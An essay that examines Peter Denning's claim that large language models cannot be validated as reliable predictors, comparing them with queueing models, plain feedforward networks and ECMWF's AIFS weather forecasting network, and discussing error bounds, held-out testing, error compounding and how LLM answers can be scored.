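# Whether large language models can be validated well enough to serve as reliable predictors

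## What validating a predictor means, and the case against language models

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce new text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT is a familiar example. People use LLMs to write, summarise and answer questions, and some now use them to forecast, in place of atmospheric or econometric models. An LLM will nearly always supply a well-written forecast on request, but readers can't tell from the writing how often such forecasts are wrong, or by how much. Engineers find this out before they rely on a model, a process they call validation.

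Peter Denning, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School and a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), doubts that anyone will validate LLMs well enough for them to serve as reliable predictors. In *Forecasting*, Denning (2025) advises people who need reliable predictions to use plainer neural networks where they can. *Communications of the ACM* posted the column in November and had run an earlier statement of the case, *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in June. In the 1970s Denning helped work out why a certain class of engineering model predicted as well as it did, and he now holds LLMs to essentially the same validation procedure he described then.

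### Recording, computing, comparing

Denning defines a model as a representation of a phenomenon that leaves out inessential details without losing fidelity. People build models to explain a phenomenon, simulate it, or predict what it will do next. In engineering, a model usually consists of equations and parameters, which are numbers that determine how the equations respond. An analyst can measure the parameters directly or fit them, which means adjusting them until the model's outputs match known examples.

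The analyst validates the model by provoking the real system and recording its response. She then gives the model the same provocation in coded form and calculates the difference between its output and the recorded response. One close match proves little, so she repeats this many times and accepts the model as a substitute for the real system if the values are consistently close. This requires a recorded response to compare with and an agreed way to measure the model's error.

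Engineers pair validation with verification, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual distinction: verification checks whether a system meets its design specifications, while validation checks whether it meets the user's operational needs. A bridge that matches its drawings exactly but is in the wrong place would pass verification and fail validation. Denning uses "verify" more loosely, for the checks users should make themselves before acting on a model's output. These checks can cover the whole model or a single answer.

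Denning's main example is the queueing network model. A computer system consists of servers, such as processors and disks, and jobs that move among them, waiting in line when a server is busy. The model reduces the system to a few numbers: the average time each server spends on a visit, the average number of visits a job makes to each server, and the number of jobs in progress. The analyst uses these to calculate throughput, the number of jobs the system finishes per second. Denning reports that extensive tests found that such models compute throughput within 5% of the true figure, which most engineers consider excellent.

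*Measuring and Calculating Queue Length Distributions* (Buzen and Denning, 1979) gave the same 5% figure for throughput, but also gave 25% for mean response time, the average time a job takes from submission to completion. The same model, with the same parameters and on the same machines, therefore has a margin five times as wide for response time as for throughput, so validating it for throughput does not validate it for response time. The newer column, *Forecasting*, mentions only throughput, but a claim that a model is "validated" is incomplete unless it specifies the output and the accuracy.

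The standard derivation of these models' equations assumed, among other things, that the system's parameters stay constant over time and that service times follow one particular probability distribution. Real computers often violate those assumptions badly. In their 1978 tutorial, *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models*, Denning and Buzen remarked that observation could disprove most of the assumptions, and that many analysts were puzzled to find the models accurate anyway. They derived the same equations from assumptions that an analyst can test by measuring a real system for a finite time, for example that about as many jobs arrive at each device as leave it. They thought, reasonably, that this let people use the models with more confidence.

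Engineers had a record of successful comparisons years before they had a satisfactory explanation for them. Validation, as Denning himself has practised it, can therefore go ahead on a system whose success nobody can yet explain. This matters for LLMs because nobody can fully explain why they answer as they do.

### From a validated model to a prediction

A validated model is one that has matched the past. Denning says that an analyst who uses it to make predictions has to assume that it will still be valid in the period she is predicting and that she can project its parameters into that period.

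An example from Denning and Buzen's tutorial shows why this matters. Forty people sit at terminals sharing one computer. Each thinks for 15 seconds between requests and waits 5 seconds for a reply, so each completes a cycle every 20 seconds, and together they send 2 jobs a second. Each job makes 10 disk requests, for a total of 20 a second. The disk needs 40 milliseconds per request and is busy 90% of the time, so it serves 22.5 requests a second. The remaining 2.5 come from batch jobs, which run in the background. Each batch job makes 5 disk requests, so the computer completes half a batch job a second.

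So far the analyst has calculated a quantity she could have measured. Now suppose the manager wants to triple the batch work, which will then take 7.5 disk requests a second. The disk can serve at most 25, which leaves at most 17.5 for the people at the terminals, or 1.75 jobs a second. At that rate, each of the forty people completes a cycle every 22.9 seconds at best. They spend 15 of those seconds thinking, so the wait rises from 5 seconds to at least 7.9.

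The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the forecast holds only if the number of people, their thinking time, the disk requests per job and the speed of the disk all stay the same when the batch load triples. Denning and Buzen call these invariance assumptions and urge the analyst to write them down, because a change can have side effects. Adding terminals, for instance, may unexpectedly reduce the number of batch jobs that the system runs at once. After the change, the analyst can compare the projected parameters with the actual ones, and separately compare projected with actual performance, to find out whether a bad forecast came from the model or from the parameters she gave it.

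Denning (2008), in *Queueing Networks*, makes the same distinction between questions that can be answered precisely from the measured data and questions about the effects of a changed configuration. *Evolving Systems*, a textbook chapter on these models, likewise states that a projection's accuracy depends on how accurately the analyst forecasts the modifications, as well as on how well the baseline model validates. In *Forecasting*, Denning writes that the uncertainty in projecting the parameters overrides the 5% figure, and that the only way to know for certain how much error it has added is to wait for the new system to run and measure it.

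This concession applies to every model, including the ones he likes. A validated error describes past comparisons, and even the best engineering model has no certified error for a changed future. Denning had already made the general point in his 2012 column for Communications of the ACM, *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*. He argued that prediction works where nature repeats itself, as it does with planets and bottlenecks, and that validated models deteriorate and need frequent revalidation. He also argued that where the outcome depends on what he calls human declarations, the decisions and commitments people make at times of their own choosing, no amount of data or computing power will make the forecast reliable. Many of the questions people want to ask an LLM are of this kind. If Denning was right, part of the difficulty lies in the questions, and a different type of model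 would face it too.

LLMs add a difficulty that Denning does not spell out, which is that their users never project the parameters. The weights stay fixed after training, and the user supplies a description of the situation, perhaps with some recent news. A queueing analyst states her assumptions about disk speeds openly, whereas an LLM's user implicitly assumes that the patterns in the training text still hold and that the description is right. When a queueing forecast fails, the analyst can compare the disk time she assumed with the real one, but no single weight in an LLM corresponds to anything she could measure. Denning and Buzen praised queueing models for isolating a few critical parameters, which made their projections easier to trust. LLMs, with their billions of weights, lack this advantage.

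### Two kinds of network and three kinds of prediction

The plain networks that Denning prefers are feedforward networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Information passes through the layers once, from input to output. To train the network, a programmer gives it many pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers.

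An LLM contains a network of this general sort. The network takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Engineers call such a system autoregressive because each step takes in the system's own earlier outputs. Denning calls it a recurrent neural network, but specialists usually keep that name for an older design, and Huang and colleagues describe LLMs as based on a newer one, the transformer. Denning's argument requires only that the system feed its outputs back in as input, which LLMs do.

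Huang and colleagues also point out that an LLM may give two different answers to the same question, whereas the image-recognition networks for which engineers developed most of their checking methods give only one. A tester therefore has to decide how many times to ask and how to handle differing answers, and a result from one procedure may not hold for another. Huang and colleagues also note that methods that work through a network's internal weights do not scale to models of this size, and they recommend testing from the outside, by inputs and outputs, which is how Denning's scheme works.

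People say that both kinds of network "predict", but the word covers at least three different tasks. The first is predicting the next token, which means continuing a text. Because the text already exists, a tester can hide the next word and score the model at once, millions of times over. The second is predicting a present fact that the user doesn't know, such as the shape of a protein or the name of the object in a photograph. The answer is already settled, so someone can check it. The third is predicting a future event, which a tester can't score until the outcome is known.

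Success at one kind of prediction is weak evidence of success at another. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, another column for Communications of the ACM, Felin and Sako ask whether LLMs' skill at predicting the next word extends to reasoning in novel situations and to real-world decisions. Most text concerns things that have already happened, and a model can continue it well without any foresight. But to correctly continue a news report dated next month, a model would in effect have to forecast the events in it. The training objective therefore allows forecasting skill to develop but doesn't guarantee it.

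The case for plain networks has the same ambiguity. Denning lists short-term weather prediction, chess and Go, and protein folding as their successes. Only weather prediction forecasts a future event. A protein-folding program works out a shape the protein already has, and a chess or Go program chooses a move.

### Denning's argument, premise by premise

Neither column lays the argument out formally. Put together, they come to this:

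1. To validate a model, one needs a precise definition of the correct output for each input. The main jobs that people give LLMs (conversation, summary, the generation of essays or images) have no such definition.
2. LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they produce nonsense or falsehoods, often in an authoritative tone. This is inherent in their design, because they derive their output from the statistics of the training text, with no outside check on truth.
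3. An LLM feeds each word it produces back into its input, and this loop amplifies the errors of the network inside.
4. A plain feedforward network that has learned from samples of a continuous bounded function has an error bound. Its output lies within some distance E of the correct value, even for inputs outside the training set, and E shrinks as the network grows.
5. If users cannot trust a system to produce true statements, it is of very limited use for prediction.

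Denning therefore concludes that it seems unlikely anyone can validate LLMs well enough to make them reliable predictors. People who want reliable predictions should use plain networks when possible. People who use LLMs anyway must verify them independently, and they remain responsible for how they use the output.

Denning thinks the lack of a correct output has more to do with human life than with machines, since it is not obvious how to measure the quality of a conversation. Developers have tried to solve this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they pay people to score responses, train a second model to predict the scores, and then retrain the LLM to get higher scores. Denning grants that this brought some improvement, but it did not guarantee good scores in future, and it added the scorers' own biases.

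The June column discusses hallucination using an engineering comparison that the November column lacks. Engineers look for a machine's safe operating range, the conditions within which it behaves as expected. Chip makers, for example, raise a chip's clock speed, record the error rate, and print a warning against running it too fast. Denning writes that researchers have found no such range for LLMs, and he doubts that any restriction on prompts will guarantee answers free of hallucination. But he thinks it likely that extensive testing could give an LLM a rated likelihood of hallucinating. He says that early attempts had brought the rate down to about 15% at best, which he considers too high for critical applications. This concedes a lot, because a measured rate is a validation result, even if a bad one here. His objection is no longer that nobody can measure the error but that the error is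 too large, and further measurement could confirm or refute that.

The error bound depends on the universal approximation theorem and on the function being approximated being both continuous and bounded. Denning calls a function continuous if a small change in the input changes the output only slightly, and bounded if its inputs and outputs stay within fixed limits. Weather can fail both conditions. It can be chaotic, so that a small local event affects the whole forecast, and he counts some of its quantities, such as the wind speed in a tornado, as unbounded. He expects networks to forecast acceptably for a few days ahead and less well after that. Image labelling fails the continuity condition because changing a few pixels can change the label. He calls such networks fragile and difficult to validate.

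These exceptions weaken his argument more than he seems to notice. He counts short-term weather prediction among the successes of plain networks, yet by his own account weather violates the theorem's conditions. Confidence in these networks can then come only from their record. People compared the forecasts with the weather and found them good for a few days. If a record is enough for a weather network, which has no error bound, the lack of a bound cannot by itself disqualify an LLM.

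The argument moves from truthfulness to prediction in its fifth premise, which Denning states in one sentence beginning with "Obviously". He supports it by saying that LLMs are bad at logic and arithmetic, including adding fractions. That claim is about particular systems at a particular time, and better systems could make it false without affecting the other premises.

### Text generators and predictors

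The premises mostly concern LLMs as general producers of text, while the conclusion concerns them as predictors. The question of whether a certain central bank will raise its interest rate in December has a correct output, yes or no, which will exist on a known day. Denning calls conversation, summary and generation fuzzy jobs, a division he credits in June to a colleague, Espen Anderson of the University of Oslo. Forecasting a dated event is not among them. His point about missing correct outputs may be entirely right about essays without applying to the central bank question.

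Hallucination and the feedback loop are ways an LLM's answers might go wrong. The validation scheme compares outputs with records, regardless of how the outputs were produced, so if invented facts and compounding errors make an LLM's forecasts worse, the comparison will show it. These problems are good reasons to expect a poor result, but they don't make the test impossible.

Denning could reply that many forecasting requests are vaguer than the one about the central bank. "What should we expect from this market?" has no outcome that anyone could score. A forecast also tends to come with reasons, and a manager who acts on a false one can be harmed even if the forecast itself was correct. Of the concerns in the two columns, the missing operating range loses the least force when applied to forecasting. It is as much a problem for a predictor as for an essay writer, perhaps more. A tester might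 establish that an LLM does well on a thousand past questions and still be unable to tell the user whether the next question is of the same kind. Nobody has found a single variable for questions in English that corresponds to clock speed.

### Validated well enough for what?

Denning's conclusion depends on the word "sufficiently", but he gives no threshold for it. One tradition sets a threshold that cannot be met. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 1994 that nobody can fully validate a numerical model of an open system, one whose inputs and surroundings the modeller never completely knows. The model may match the data only because its errors cancel out, and it may not match later data. Denning and Buzen made a similar argument in 1978 about traditional queueing theory, saying that no measurement, however complete, could establish beyond doubt that its hypotheses about causes were true.

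LLMs fail that standard, but so do climate models, econometric models and every queueing model whose forecast depends on next year's workload. The standard therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these models to another. Denning cannot mean this standard, because he counts queueing models as validated.

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues instead that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Engineers already work this way. They accept a 5% error in predicted throughput because nobody choosing a server needs better, and a 25% error in response time may be acceptable for one design decision but not for another. On this view, a predictor is reliable when its errors on a stated kind of question are known and small enough for the decision at hand. The same LLM could then be reliable for a shopkeeper ordering stock but unreliable for the military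 commander in Denning's example, who might start a war based on invented field reports.

Whether an LLM is worth consulting also depends on what the user would otherwise rely on. In the 2012 column, Denning described the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 27,450 predictions by 284 experts, who did no better overall than random guessing. An LLM with sizeable errors might still be worth consulting if the alternative is experts like these, but it might not be if the user has a good physical model.

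If validating a model means showing that it is adequate for a particular purpose, the question of whether anyone can validate LLMs becomes many smaller questions, each of which somebody could in principle answer by testing. That weakens Denning's general verdict. But it also means that a good result for one purpose is little evidence about the others, which seems to help his case.

Denning's claim that nobody can validate an LLM is also hard to reconcile with his advice that users verify the model independently before they decide anything. If nobody can validate an LLM, then an office worker can't either, and he is asking her to do what the laboratories have failed to do. If she can do it for her own questions and her own tolerance of error, then validation is possible in the one sense that matters to her. Denning may mainly have single answers in mind, as when he tells lawyers to check that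 the sources an LLM has named exist. That is sound advice for lawyers, but nobody can look up December's interest rate in advance. Until the outcome is known, the user of a forecast can check the facts and reasoning that came with it, and how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

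## Whether plain feedforward networks carry a guarantee that language models lack

Denning's advice to choose plain feedforward networks over LLMs depends on an error bound that he attributes to the plain networks. He relies on the universal approximation theorem, which is sound but doesn't apply to trained networks in the way he suggests. If he were right, the user of a plain network would start with an assurance that no amount of testing could give the user of an LLM.

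### What the universal approximation theorem establishes

George Cybenko published a version of the theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a more general one the same year. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here x is the input, m is the number of hidden units, and the a's, w's and b's are adjustable numbers. The function σ is fixed and continuous, and approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. For any continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero, some choice of m and the adjustable numbers makes |f(x) − g(x)| smaller than ε at every x in the region.

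Denning is right that there is a bound and that it covers every input, but the target function g must be fully specified first, and the network is then one that could be built to fit it. Sutherland (2025) shows this with a short proof in *Universal Approximation*, a set of university lecture notes. The proof starts with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M, and a tolerance ε. Sutherland divides the interval into M/ε equal steps and gives each step one hidden unit, which switches on when the input passes the step's left edge. That unit's output weight is the amount by which the target has changed since the previous edge. The network's output is therefore a staircase that equals the target at every edge, and between two edges the target can't move by more than ε. For a slope of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes 1,000 units.

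The builder set that network's weights directly from the target function, without training. Anyone who can do that already has the function and doesn't need a network to predict its values.

The number of units the construction needs also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. If the target barely changes when no input moves by more than 0.1, a similar construction needs on the order of ten units for one input and ten billion for ten inputs. Sutherland points out that approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires this growth, so a cleverer proof wouldn't remove it.

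Denning's two columns describe a stronger guarantee than the theorem's. In November he writes that after training the network is within E of the true function, and that this "works even if the input x is not in the training set". In June he had written in Communications of the ACM that E shrinks with larger training sets as well as larger networks. But the theorem does not involve a training set. Sutherland asks whether a learning algorithm that fits its data well, in a large enough class of functions, must also do well on new data, and answers "Maybe not."

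### A spike that the samples miss

A function can be zero between 0 and 1 except on one stretch of width 0.0001, where it rises to 1 and falls straight back to 0. Such a function is continuous and bounded, so it meets both of Denning's conditions. The theorem guarantees that some network stays within 0.01 of it everywhere, and the staircase recipe produces one with two million units.

Suppose a programmer who doesn't know about the spike draws 1,000 inputs at random and records the outputs. Each draw misses the spike with probability 0.9999, so the probability that they all miss it is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.90. If they all miss, a network that outputs zero everywhere will fit the data perfectly but be wrong by 1 at the top of the spike. Making the network larger won't help, because the data contain no sign of the spike. Drawing about 30,000 samples would bring the chance of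 missing it below 5%. But unless she knows how narrow a spike can be, she can't tell whether she needs 30,000 samples or 30 million.

A version of Denning's claim does hold. Suppose a physicist knows that the target's slope never exceeds M, and she takes samples at an even spacing h. She trains a network that matches every sample exactly, and she checks that the network's slope never exceeds M either. Any new input between samples lies within h/2 of one of them. The target and the network agree at that sample, and each can change by at most Mh/2 between there and the new input, so they differ by at most Mh. This bounds the error for inputs outside the training set, and the bound shrinks as the data grow, just as he says. It requires a known limit on how fast the target changes and the same limit on the network, and continuity alone guarantees neither. Physicists do know such limits for some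 processes. Sampling this way is practical with one or two input variables, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of variables as fast as the number of units did, and a global weather model has an enormous number of them.

### Approximation, training and generalisation

*How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* (Kutyniok, 2024) gives three separate reasons a trained network can be wrong: approximation error, error due to the learning algorithm, and out-of-sample error. Approximation error is the gap that remains between the target and the best network of a given design. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can make this gap as small as desired.

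The learning algorithm adds error when it fails to find the weights that best fit the examples. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding those weights, and Sutherland notes that this is true even for a network with one unit of a common type. Programmers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kutyniok writes that it is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, though in practice it usually finds a good one.

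Out-of-sample error, also called generalisation error, is the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new inputs. The spike was an example of this error. Kutyniok reports that mathematicians have proved error bounds for trained networks in many, often specialised, settings. She regards such bounds as the goal of the research rather than something users already have. She adds that, for certain problems, researchers have shown that no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee any given accuracy.

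The flexibility that makes the theorem true also makes generalisation harder to guarantee. A class of networks that can approximate every continuous function can also reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of any finite set of points, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't rule out any labelling of other points. Sutherland concludes that, at least for yes-or-no classification, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a given accuracy in all cases when learning such a class.

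Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers, the design behind current LLMs, can also approximate any continuous function that maps sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Sutherland points out that some neural network approximates the response of a very smart human to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some extremely large decision tree (a program that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions). The continuity condition also excludes less than Denning implies. No continuous function stays close to a sudden jump at every point, but a steep enough ramp makes the average error as small as one likes. If universal approximation were a reason to trust plain networks, it would also be a reason to trust LLMs and decision trees.

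### The held-out test

People justifiably trust some trained networks, usually on the basis of a held-out test. The tester sets aside examples that played no part in training, runs the finished model on them and measures its error rate. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far this measured rate is likely to be from the true rate. If the test uses n independent examples, the chance that the two rates differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). About 4,600 independent examples are therefore enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

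The formula is the same for any predictor. It doesn't include the number of weights or the architecture, and the target needn't be continuous, so the same 4,600 examples would be enough to test a plain network or an LLM. The inequality covers counts of right and wrong answers and any score that always lies between 0 and 1. If an LLM gives different answers to the same question, the tester can ask each question once and include the variation in the error she measures.

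However, a held-out test is valid only under strict conditions: the examples must be independent of one another, they must come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on, and nobody may adjust the model after looking at the results. The test also provides less than Denning's E, because it measures how often errors happen, whereas E would limit the size of every error. The network that always outputs zero is wrong on at most one input in 10,000, so it would get through 4,600 random test inputs without a mistake about 63% of the time. That score would fairly reflect how rarely it fails, but a user who would be ruined by that one input needs more than an error rate.

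Protein structure prediction, which Denning lists among the successes of plain networks, earned its reputation through testing. Since 1994 the organisers of a trial called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not made public, so no team can have trained on the answers. Research teams receive only each protein's sequence and submit a predicted shape, which independent assessors compare with the laboratory result. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 on the main measure of agreement, and this result convinced biologists.

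AlphaFold 2 isn't a very good example of a plain network, either. It uses attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and it passes its draft structure back through the network several times before giving a final answer. DeepMind's researchers call this recycling, and it counts as feedback by Denning's definition.

### The loop inside a language model

Denning's other reason for distrusting LLMs is that they feed each new token back into their input. He takes an LLM to be a recurrent network, but it is a transformer, and the difference affects how errors can spread. A standard recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, at each token. Whatever it retains from the first sentence has to survive every later update. A transformer computes each new token from all the text so far, using attention to weight the earlier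 tokens by relevance. Programs store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them all from the text.

An error in a transformer's loop is therefore a wrong word in the text, which later words can contradict or correct but not remove. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) raises the concern that an early error may spread through the remaining reasoning, because each chosen token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Denning writes that the loop tends to amplify low-probability outcomes. This might happen because the program usually picks each token partly at random, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one, which the next step takes as given.

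People usually quantify this by assuming a small chance of error at every token. If it is 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. Over 5,000 tokens it is under 1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun popularised the argument in 2023 with a slide on which he called autoregressive LLMs doomed. The argument assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

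Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those assumptions hold in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave LLMs a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any working, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

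Accuracy wasn't constant, and part of the reason supports Denning. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models performed well with a long, correct record but still made more errors when the record was faulty. On this evidence, the compounding argument underestimates such models' errors, because it treats errors as independent when one error makes the next more likely.

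The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same pattern, and these models also work through each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. The team also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Sinha and colleagues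 caution that success at such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and they found that earlier errors also led to later ones in more realistic tests of LLMs acting as agents.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, such as those in factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context, and that the rest are easy to predict and become easier as the text grows. Reliability would then depend on the number of key tokens rather than on the length of the answer.

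Concentrating the risk on a few key tokens does little by itself to make long answers more reliable. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has one expected error, and all the risk falls on 90 key tokens. Each key token then has an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance of an answer with no errors is still 37%, the same as if the risk were spread evenly. Long answers can stay reliable in Arbuzov and colleagues' model because of a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They describe their work as a synthesis of other people's findings and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the model's quantities together on one benchmark.

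They are more convincing when they point out that LLMs correct themselves in the middle of an answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), part of the theory on Denning's side, studies how quickly the quality of an answer can fall as the model writes it, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a task where one wrong token spoils the output, but less so for a forecast, where the model may write several pages and correct a misread date before giving its probability.

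### Weather networks that feed on their own output

Denning thinks well of neural networks for short-range weather prediction, but the best-known ones contain the loop he objects to. Each takes in the state of the atmosphere, computes the state a few hours later, and uses that result as its next input. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produced single forecasts this way. DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, produced ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain they are. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) describe both as comparable in accuracy to the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

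ECMWF has also built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which it ran on trial from October 2023 and made operational in February 2025. AIFS has a transformer at its core. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, explain that it uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast takes forty passes through the network. They first train it to predict a single step from real data, then to continue from its own predictions for up to twelve steps, or three days, so that its training includes the kind of flawed input it will later produce for itself.

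Meteorologists report accuracy separately for each lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes one of ECMWF's long-running measures, the number of days before a score called the anomaly correlation drops below 80%. The score measures how well the predicted departures from normal conditions match the real ones. Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023. In the medium range, which runs to about two weeks, its anomaly correlation over the Northern Hemisphere was as good as the physics model's at a lead time 12 to 24 hours shorter.

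The network has mostly kept its lead in operational use. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its medium-range errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model's. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to underestimate their strength. Moldovan and colleagues similarly found that the network predicted rainfall of more than 10 millimetres too rarely. They attribute this largely to training that penalises large errors heavily, which encourages smoothed-out forecasts.

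ECMWF built both systems, so it was reporting on its own work. Kocsis and Baran, at the University of Debrecen, compared wind-speed forecasts from the two ensembles with measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics model was clearly better at every lead time from one day to fifteen. Correcting statistically for each system's usual errors closed most of the gap, though the physics model kept an advantage at short range. ECMWF's advisory committee had judged AIFS's wind forecasts to be better, especially over Europe, with larger gains over flat ground. The grids may explain some of the disagreement. AIFS's grid points are about 30 kilometres apart and the physics model's about 9, which would matter most at stations in hilly country.

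Feedback does cause errors to accumulate over longer forecasts, as Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) found in *AIFS-SUBS* when they extended the network to six weeks. One of their remedies was to lengthen each step from six hours to 24, which cuts the passes in a six-week forecast from 168 to 42. They tested on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of training, and scored weekly averages because nobody can predict the weather of a particular day that far ahead.

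In the Northern Hemisphere, the network was slightly better than the physics model at predicting surface weather in the first week, and about level with it for most quantities after that. In the tropics, it was better for two weeks and then mostly level, but by weeks five and six it was worse on a few quantities, including temperature near the ground. The held-out years fall in the middle of the training years, so this did not test the network on the future. But ECMWF also entered a version of the network in a public contest from August 2025 to February 2026, in which forecasts were submitted before the weather happened. That version scored slightly better than the physics model three and four weeks ahead. No model is very skilful at this range, so matching the physics model is a modest achievement.

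The later results don't support the comparison in Denning's June column, which said that networks become unreliable beyond a few days, because traditional numerical models tolerate chaotic events better. He is right that a loop can amplify errors, and the ECMWF researchers redesigned their network to limit this. But they could also measure the amplified error at each lead time and tell users how many days ahead the forecasts are useful, which is the kind of operating range he says nobody has found for LLMs.

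Weather forecasters can compare each step of a forecast with the observed weather and measure how the error grows from hour to hour. Testers of LLMs can't do this for the sentences a model writes before it gives a probability, because there is no record to compare them with, and for many of them it isn't clear what the correct sentence would have been.

### Small changes in the input

Denning's remaining worry is that networks are fragile, and he gives image labellers as an example. Kutyniok agrees that networks are often very sensitive to small changes in the input, and a weather network has had a milder form of the problem.

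In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its analysis, the estimate of the current state of the atmosphere from which every forecast starts. Slides from ECMWF (2026) report that the new analysis was more accurate than the old one, but that forecasts from AIFS, a neural network, became significantly worse when they started from it. This happened because the network had adapted to the quirks of the old analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

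Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the repair in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. They had five months of trial data from the new system, and mixing these with older data at the end of training worked better than finishing on the new data alone. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although Arctic temperature forecasts remained up to 30% worse when judged against the new analysis. They found the problem before the upgrade reached users because they had compared the network's forecasts with the record again, and an error bound derived from the smoothness of the atmosphere wouldn't have revealed it.

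Still, a difference of degree favours Denning. A temperature error that grows by a fifth is a nuisance, but an image labeller that switches from one object to another has failed completely. Physical quantities also have limits that engineers know in advance. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, so Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that makes negative values impossible, which also improved the rain forecasts. Where an output changes gradually with its inputs, a good result at one point is some evidence about nearby points, so a tester can cover the range with a manageable number of checks if there are few inputs.

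Questions in English don't have neighbours in this sense. "Will the central bank raise its rate by December?" and "Will the central bank raise its rate in December?" differ by one word, but if the bank raises its rate in October and then leaves it alone, the right answers are yes and no. An LLM's output therefore sometimes needs to change sharply when the wording barely changes. This also means a tester can't space her questions evenly and rely on smoothness to cover the gaps between them. She has to define a population of questions, draw from it at random, and settle for an error rate.

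## Whether a language model's answers can be scored

To measure an LLM's error rate on randomly drawn questions, a tester has to mark each answer, and how well she can do this depends mostly on what she asked. Denning's first premise is that she can't do it at all, because nobody can define the correct output of a conversation, a summary or an essay. But his other complaints assume that people have marked LLMs' answers. He gives percentages for how often LLMs state falsehoods and says they get sums wrong, which somebody had to find out by comparing their answers with the right ones.

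### Open text and closed questions

Denning is largely right about open-ended text. Developers often show people two responses and ask which is better, and people often disagree. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that two human judges picked the same winner in 81% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 85%. Many testers now save money by using one LLM to mark another's work, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these automatic markers sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. With enough comparisons, a tester can establish that people prefer one model to another, but she doesn't get an error she can check against a tolerance, as an engineer can check an error in predicted throughput against a 5% limit.

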